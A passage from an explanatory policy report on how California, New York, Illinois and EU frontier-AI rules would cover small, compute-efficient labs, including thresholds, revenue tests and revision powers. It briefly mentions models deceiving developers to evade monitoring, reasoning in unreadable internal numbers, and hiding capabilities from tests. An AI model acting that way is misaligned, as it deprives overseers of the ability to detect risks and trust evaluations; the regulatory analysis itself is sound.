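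Customer pressure on entrants to adopt safety practices is largely untested. Flapping Airplanes has no product on sale, according to Stanciuc, and Mirendil has disclosed no revenue. AMI Labs expected to need about a year before it had anything usable in a product (Becher, 2026, *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*). The health-technology company Nabla has preferential access to AMI's technology, so medical buyers may be among the first to ask for evidence that it is safe. DeepSeek and Mistral already have many users, but neither has published a full framework.

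### What the American state laws require

Three states have passed laws regulating developers of frontier models. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three use the same definitions, which appear in the full text of the Californian law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of any companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner, was more than $500 million in the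 previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer has some basic duties:

- It must publish a short report with each new model, giving details such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions.
- It must report critical safety incidents. These include certain deaths and injuries, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.
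- It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

California and Illinois also forbid frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report dangers. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework as well. For each new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

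| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| Further duties of large developers | An anonymous channel for staff to report dangers | A disclosure statement, renewed every two years | A yearly disclosure statement, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
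| Largest penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The New York details come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois's audit is the most demanding item in the table. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, see unredacted documents, and report any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with suitable redactions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state's framework requirement also begins in 2028.

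None of these laws requires developers to read a chain of thought or use any other particular method, so a change of architecture would not make the laws obsolete. But the duty to report a deceptive model only helps if the developer notices the deception, and a company might miss it if its model reasons in internal numbers rather than in readable text.

The smaller companies' duties are also hard to enforce. The penalty clauses in California's and New York's laws apply only to large frontier developers, as does the one in the version of the Illinois bill that passed its first chamber. A small frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but would apparently face no fine under these clauses. California's new whistleblower rules provide separate remedies in court, but they protect only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical incidents. A laboratory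 without safety staff might have no such employee, though the state's older whistleblower law would still protect its workers.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a lower threshold and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception. The provider then has to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a company with no revenue could face a large fine.

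The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, though companies that don't sign it still have to comply with the Act by some other means. Those that sign agree to a more detailed way of meeting these duties, which includes a written safety framework.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers computing power along with other evidence, such as test results and the number of users.

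### A laboratory with forty staff

Suppose a laboratory with forty staff and no revenue trains a model that matches the frontier with a tenth of the computing power. Its small staff doesn't exempt it, since none of these thresholds is based on the number of employees. Whether it meets them depends on how much computing power the leaders use.

If the leaders' largest runs have reached 5 × 10²⁷ operations, as the growth trend suggests, the laboratory used 5 × 10²⁶, five times the American threshold. But if the leader's run was the size of Grok 4's, the laboratory used 5 × 10²⁵, half the threshold. The last column of the table covers the brain-like method that Steven Byrnes expects.

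| Law | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 2 × 10²² operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Basic duties already apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| New York RAISE Act | Basic duties from January 2027 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Illinois SB 315 | Basic duties from January 2027 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties once it offers the model in the EU | The same | Systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designates the model |

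The middle column may be the most realistic. The $1 billion start-up described earlier could afford a final run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so none of the three state laws would cover it, even if its model matched the best in the world. At the same prices, reaching the American threshold would cost about $190 million.

Rojas reports that one researcher at Mirendil, working with AI agents, trained the company's first model for less than $10 million, including experiments and the agents' own costs. At $2.74 per chip-hour, that would buy at most about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the threshold. Nobody has shown that this model is near the frontier, but a much better method could make a model trained with that little compute dangerous.

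A laboratory in the first column would still have few duties until it had high revenue. Suppose it starts training a model in March 2027, releases it that September and earns $600 million in 2028. It becomes a frontier developer as soon as training starts. Investors' money doesn't count as revenue, and the laws use the previous calendar year's revenue, so it becomes a large developer only on 1 January 2029. It can therefore sell a frontier model for 15 months before any state requires a safety framework. In Illinois, the duty to hire an auditor begins 90 days after that.

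A takeover by Google, for example, would speed this up because Google's revenue would count immediately. A minority investment like the one Google plans in Discovery Loop would have this effect only if it gave Google control.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, these laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. That would include AMI Labs, which is based in Paris, if it trained a large enough model and offered it in those states. But a model also has to have learned from a broad data set and be general in its output to count as a "frontier model". The maker of a world model for factory robots, or of a system that learned from very little data, could argue that its model didn't qualify, however much computing power was used to train it.

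### Thresholds or tests of capability

With a computing threshold, a company can work out in advance whether the law will cover it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. An inspector can check the result against the company's cloud bills. Revenue is also easy to check, and a company that earns $500 million can afford lawyers and auditors. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", which is reasonable as long as small companies are behind it.

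The forty-person laboratory is small but not behind. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further laws may then be needed. New York came closer to covering such a company. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state originally defined a large developer by computing power, then replaced that definition with California's revenue test. Under the original test, a laboratory that had spent heavily on training might have had all the law's duties before its first sale.

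A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for earlier years, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in about 27 months. Growing budgets will also bring many more models above the threshold. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law could then cover many models well behind the frontier but miss a leading model trained with less computing power.

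A test of capability avoids both errors in principle. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is dangerous whether it is a transformer or a copy of the brain's learning method, and whatever it cost to train. But a company cannot know whether the law covers it until somebody has tested its model. The company might run weak tests to stay outside the law, and a model might hide what it can do. Tests also go out of date, so a legislature would have to let an agency choose them.

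A combined rule would reduce the cost. For example, the law could require cheap screening tests for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and impose the heavier duties only on models that do well in them. Most small companies would then have to do little more than run the tests. Thinking Machines has shown that a start-up can arrange outside testing before a release. Mirendil's first model might be large enough for screening, but the system Byrnes imagines would be far too small. Regulators would therefore still need a power like the Commission's to designate individual models.

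### Who can change the thresholds

The Commission has the strongest power to revise its rules. It can designate individual models, and it can also change the computing threshold without a new Act, though the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object to such a change. The European law is therefore the best suited to covering an efficient entrant, provided that officials learn about its model in time.

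California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. It has to consider how early a company could tell whether the law covers it, how simple the definitions are and whether outsiders could check them. But only the legislature can adopt its recommendations. Illinois will publish suggested updates to its law every year from 2029.

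New York will publish suggestions starting in 2028, and its new office inside the Department of Financial Services can also make rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights this rulemaking power, which is broader than any in California's version. The office can implement the law and consider extra reporting requirements, but the text does not expressly allow it to lower the computing threshold or remove the revenue test.

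If California's legislature acted on the first recommendations in 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. That would probably be soon enough for a method that needed several rounds of funding and years of growth. In Byrnes's much faster scenario, an amended law could easily take effect too late.
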